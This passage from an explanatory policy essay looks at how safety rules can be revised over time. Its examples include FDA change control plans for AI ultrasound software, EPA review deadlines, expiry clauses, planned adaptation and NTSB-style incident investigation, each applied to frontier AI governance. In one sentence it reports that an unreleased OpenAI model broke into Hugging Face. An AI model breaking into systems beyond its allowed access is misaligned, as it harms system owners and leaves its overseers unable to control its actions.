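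The company Caption Health obtained the first such authorisation, according to DiMe's *Caption Health Case Study*. Its software, Caption Guidance, helps medical staff capture ultrasound images of the heart. Innolitics' *Caption Guidance*, a copy of the FDA's record, dates the authorisation to 7 February 2020. The company used the plan to move the software to new hardware and improve its algorithms without further submissions.

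Caption Health later added a change control plan to a second product that the FDA had already cleared. It estimates ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. The FDA's decision summary includes the planned changes in the device's design specifications. In June 2026, the FDA (2026) published an order that put this type of software in class II, the middle of its three risk classes, and made the change control plan part of the definition.

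Suppose a plan for such a device allows retraining on images from a new brand of ultrasound machine, as long as the average error on 500 new patients stays below 5 percentage points. The manufacturer can release a retrained version with an error of 4.6 points, but not one with an error of 5.2. Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* explains that a change needs a new submission if it is outside the plan or fails its criteria.

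The method works only if the manufacturer knows in advance what it will want to change and how to measure the result. That is realistic for software that has one medical purpose and whose output can be compared with a correct answer. The developer of a general-purpose model can't list the abilities its next model will have, so a plan could cover routine updates but not the changes that matter most for safety.

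A standards committee could still use the idea in its own text. For example, it could agree to replace a hacking test with a harder one from a reserve list within 30 days of any model scoring above 90%. The committee would discuss the principle once and not have to meet every time a test became too easy.

### Review dates and expiry clauses

A fixed review date requires people to look at a rule even if nothing has obviously gone wrong. In 1977, the US Congress told the EPA to review its limits on six air pollutants every five years. The agency often missed the deadline, but because the deadline was set in law, outsiders could sue to enforce it. The agency began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to proceed. McCray and colleagues found that it had completed reviews for all six pollutants, tightening some limits and relaxing others.

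Promises without that backing have a worse record. McCray and colleagues found six policy statements in which US agencies promised to review their rules every two, three or five years, but could not confirm that any of these promises had been kept. Four presidents from Carter to Clinton also told agencies to re-examine old rules. Only the first President Bush's 1992 order, which gave agencies 90 days, led to a public account of what they did, and an economist who had advised him found it hard to identify specific changes that resulted.

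An expiry clause is stronger, because a rule or approval ends on a set date unless somebody renews it. Expiry dates are usually safer on approvals than on protections. Anyone who dislikes a protection can let it lapse by delaying its renewal. Delaying the renewal of an approval hurts the company that holds it, so the company has a reason to apply, and it also has the information to support its case.

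The Commission's powers to amend parts of the EU AI Act last five years, but this is a mild form of expiry date because the powers renew automatically unless lawmakers object. Legislators can also cancel a deadline when it becomes inconvenient, as the US Congress did in 2022 for the last two versions of the 737 MAX.

Zietsman wants expiry conditions in every document that governs an AI system, down to the instructions a company gives an agent. Each document would state the events that end its validity, the maximum time between reviews and who is responsible for starting them. Zietsman examined 34 instruction files for AI coding agents from public GitHub projects and found that none stated when it expired.

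This result warrants caution. Zietsman devised the scoring system, and AI models applied it. A companion paper, *Structural Quality Gaps in Practitioner AI Governance Prompts* (Zietsman, 2026), used an earlier version of the system on the same files, and the models' scores differed widely, with Claude averaging 2.24 out of 5 and Gemini 3.68. The highest-scoring file was Zietsman's own, as the paper discloses.

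The finding about expiry is more solid than the total scores, because five AI raters all gave every file zero and a reader can check the files for a date or condition. Its implications for safety are less clear. The study included only files edited in the previous six months, so maintainers were revising them even without an expiry date. Instructions for a coding agent are also very different from a law or a frontier safety framework, and California already requires large developers to review their frameworks every year. Zietsman's proposal would be most useful for documents that people write once and never revisit, which the study's selection rules tended to exclude.

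### Planning to learn

A review achieves little if the reviewers have no more information than the people who wrote the rule. McCray and colleagues use the term "planned adaptation" for programmes that commit in advance to reconsidering a policy and systematically collect new evidence for that decision.

Researchers looked at 32 US initiatives for revising existing rules, most of them on health, safety or the environment, and found that only five met their criteria. They excluded more than half because they could not confirm that agencies had carried out the initiatives or changed any substantive rules. In some others, agencies changed rules without studying their effects. The highway safety agency, by contrast, published a series of studies on how well its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which the results had led to a change in those rules.

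The five that qualified were:

- the EPA's limits on air pollutants
- aviation safety, through independent accident investigations
- monitoring of medicines after they go on sale
- recommended intakes of nutrients for people
- nutrient requirements for animals

Planned adaptation is less common than five out of 32, because the 32 programmes already had a reputation for reviewing rules. But there may be other examples, since the search was informal and covered only the United States, and the paper is from 2010.

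The work on airborne particles was the most complete. Congress gave the EPA much more research money than it had requested, and the National Academies helped direct a ten-year programme at questions the next reviews would have to answer. Without a planned review, agencies and researchers have little reason to study a decision that everyone treats as final.

All five programmes also separated the people who assessed the evidence from those who decided whether to change the rule. Frontier AI developers do both jobs under their own frameworks, though they sometimes ask outsiders such as METR to check their conclusions. A law could have an independent institute assess the evidence and leave the decision to the company or a regulator.

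Planned adaptation is unpopular with the people who would have to do it. The researchers found no agency that had promoted it enthusiastically, and where they could trace its origin, outsiders such as Congress had imposed it. Officials worried about the cost, about appearing to change their minds, and about whether it was fair to enforce a rule that might soon be relaxed. Reviews can also lose their funding. Scientists once reviewed the human nutrition standards about every five years, but after core funding ended in 1995, each review needed separate sponsors.

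Kenneth Oye, one of the three researchers, describes a version for new medicines, called adaptive licensing, in *Lessons of the Past* (2016). Under this approach, a regulator approves a drug earlier but only for certain patients, follows what happens to them, and then changes the licence. The conference where he presented this also discussed adaptive rules for autonomous cars and synthetic biology (IRGC, *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation Conference Report*, 2018).

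An AI company could release an agent in a similar way. It might let 1,000 customers use the agent to pay invoices of up to €100, check every payment for three months, and then raise the limit or withdraw the permission. The checking is essential. Oye's slides distinguish patients whom doctors treat and observe from those they only treat, and the regulator learns nothing from the second group.

### Learning from incidents

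Accident investigation is a form of planned adaptation without a timetable. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) keeps teams ready to examine every civil aviation accident and sends its recommendations to the authorities that write the rules.

Until 1975, the board was part of the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. The year before, cargo doors on some DC-10 airliners had failed in flight. Critics accused the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House of resisting the board's recommendations about the doors, and Congress made the board independent. FAA staff can still help with an investigation, but they cannot take part in deciding the probable cause. According to a congressional report cited by McCray and colleagues, the board had issued more than 10,000 recommendations across all kinds of transport, and the authorities had carried out over 80% of them.

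The obvious weakness is that somebody usually has to be hurt first. The NTSB reduces this problem by studying near misses and keeping a database that can reveal patterns across accidents. AI developers have near misses too. For example, OpenAI began rewriting its framework after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face. But no independent body does the NTSB's job for AI, so the public mostly depends on companies to investigate themselves.

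Incidents also go unreported when nobody recognises them. A plane crash is hard to miss, but a doctor who sees a patient get worse has to suspect the drug, question the decision to prescribe it and find time to write a report. AI failures will often be hard to recognise too. If an AI recruitment agent unfairly rejects a good applicant, the applicant sees only a rejection email and can't tell that the decision was unfair. Regulators who rely on reports will therefore hear about dramatic failures sooner than common ones, and may revise the wrong rules first.

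### Easy to revise, easy to weaken

The main objection to all these devices is that a company can use a quick procedure to remove a safeguard as well as to add one. Anthropic narrowed a security requirement eight days before it released a model under that requirement. Nobody could have done that to DO-178C, because its committee needed near-unanimity. On this view, a slow standard is worth the delays because companies can't easily weaken it when they are under pressure.

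The objection is strong, but slow revision protects only a rule's wording. Its effect can still change, as happens when the rule on structural coverage is applied to neural networks. Loosening a rule can also be right, as when the EPA relaxed limits after reviewing the science. If developers could never relax a rule, they would have good reason to avoid strict rules while the evidence was uncertain. A sensible procedure would therefore make loosening harder than tightening, but still possible.

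**Published reasons** are the least burdensome safeguard. California already requires large developers to publish reasons for material changes to their frameworks, but they can do so after the change, and a company can nearly always find a respectable reason. Publication works better if the standard also records why each requirement exists, because readers can then check whether that reason still applies. In aviation, DO-248C gives a rationale for each of DO-178C's objectives, although the committee finished it too late to use in its own debates.

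**Outside approval** means that someone who gains nothing from a weaker rule must agree to a change before it is made. The approver should compare the new text with both the original and the previous version, since a company could otherwise remove a protection through a series of small changes. Approval takes time and money, and it fails if the approver depends on the company for funding or information. In a lighter version, modeled on the NTSB, an independent body would publish its view of the evidence and the rule-maker would keep the final decision.

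**A ban on loosening without new evidence** would apply DO-330's burden of proof to the standard itself. Anyone who wanted to relax a requirement would have to show that the original reason for it no longer held. A study showing that an ability is less dangerous than people feared would count, but a competitor's decision to release a risky model would not, because it does not make the company's own model safer. Such a rule would have prevented Anthropic from making its promise to pause depend on its competitors.

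This safeguard has two drawbacks. Many early AI thresholds were guesses, and there may be no evidence that could overturn a guess. Developers who know they can't easily reverse a rule may also choose vague or lenient ones at the start. A committee could reduce both problems by recording how strong the evidence for each requirement is, so that a threshold that began as a guess would take less evidence to change than one based on an accident.

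A committee could apply a loosened requirement only to models that start testing after the change. A company would then gain nothing by getting a rule weakened just before a release, and if the change was justified, its next model would benefit within months.

A regulator could tighten a standard immediately, with a time limit to stop hasty restrictions from becoming permanent. For example, after a serious theft, it might ban AI agents from making payments for six months and let the ban lapse unless an investigation supports it. An emergency rule like this is an exception to the principle that protections should not expire, because the regulator has to write it before anyone knows what went wrong.
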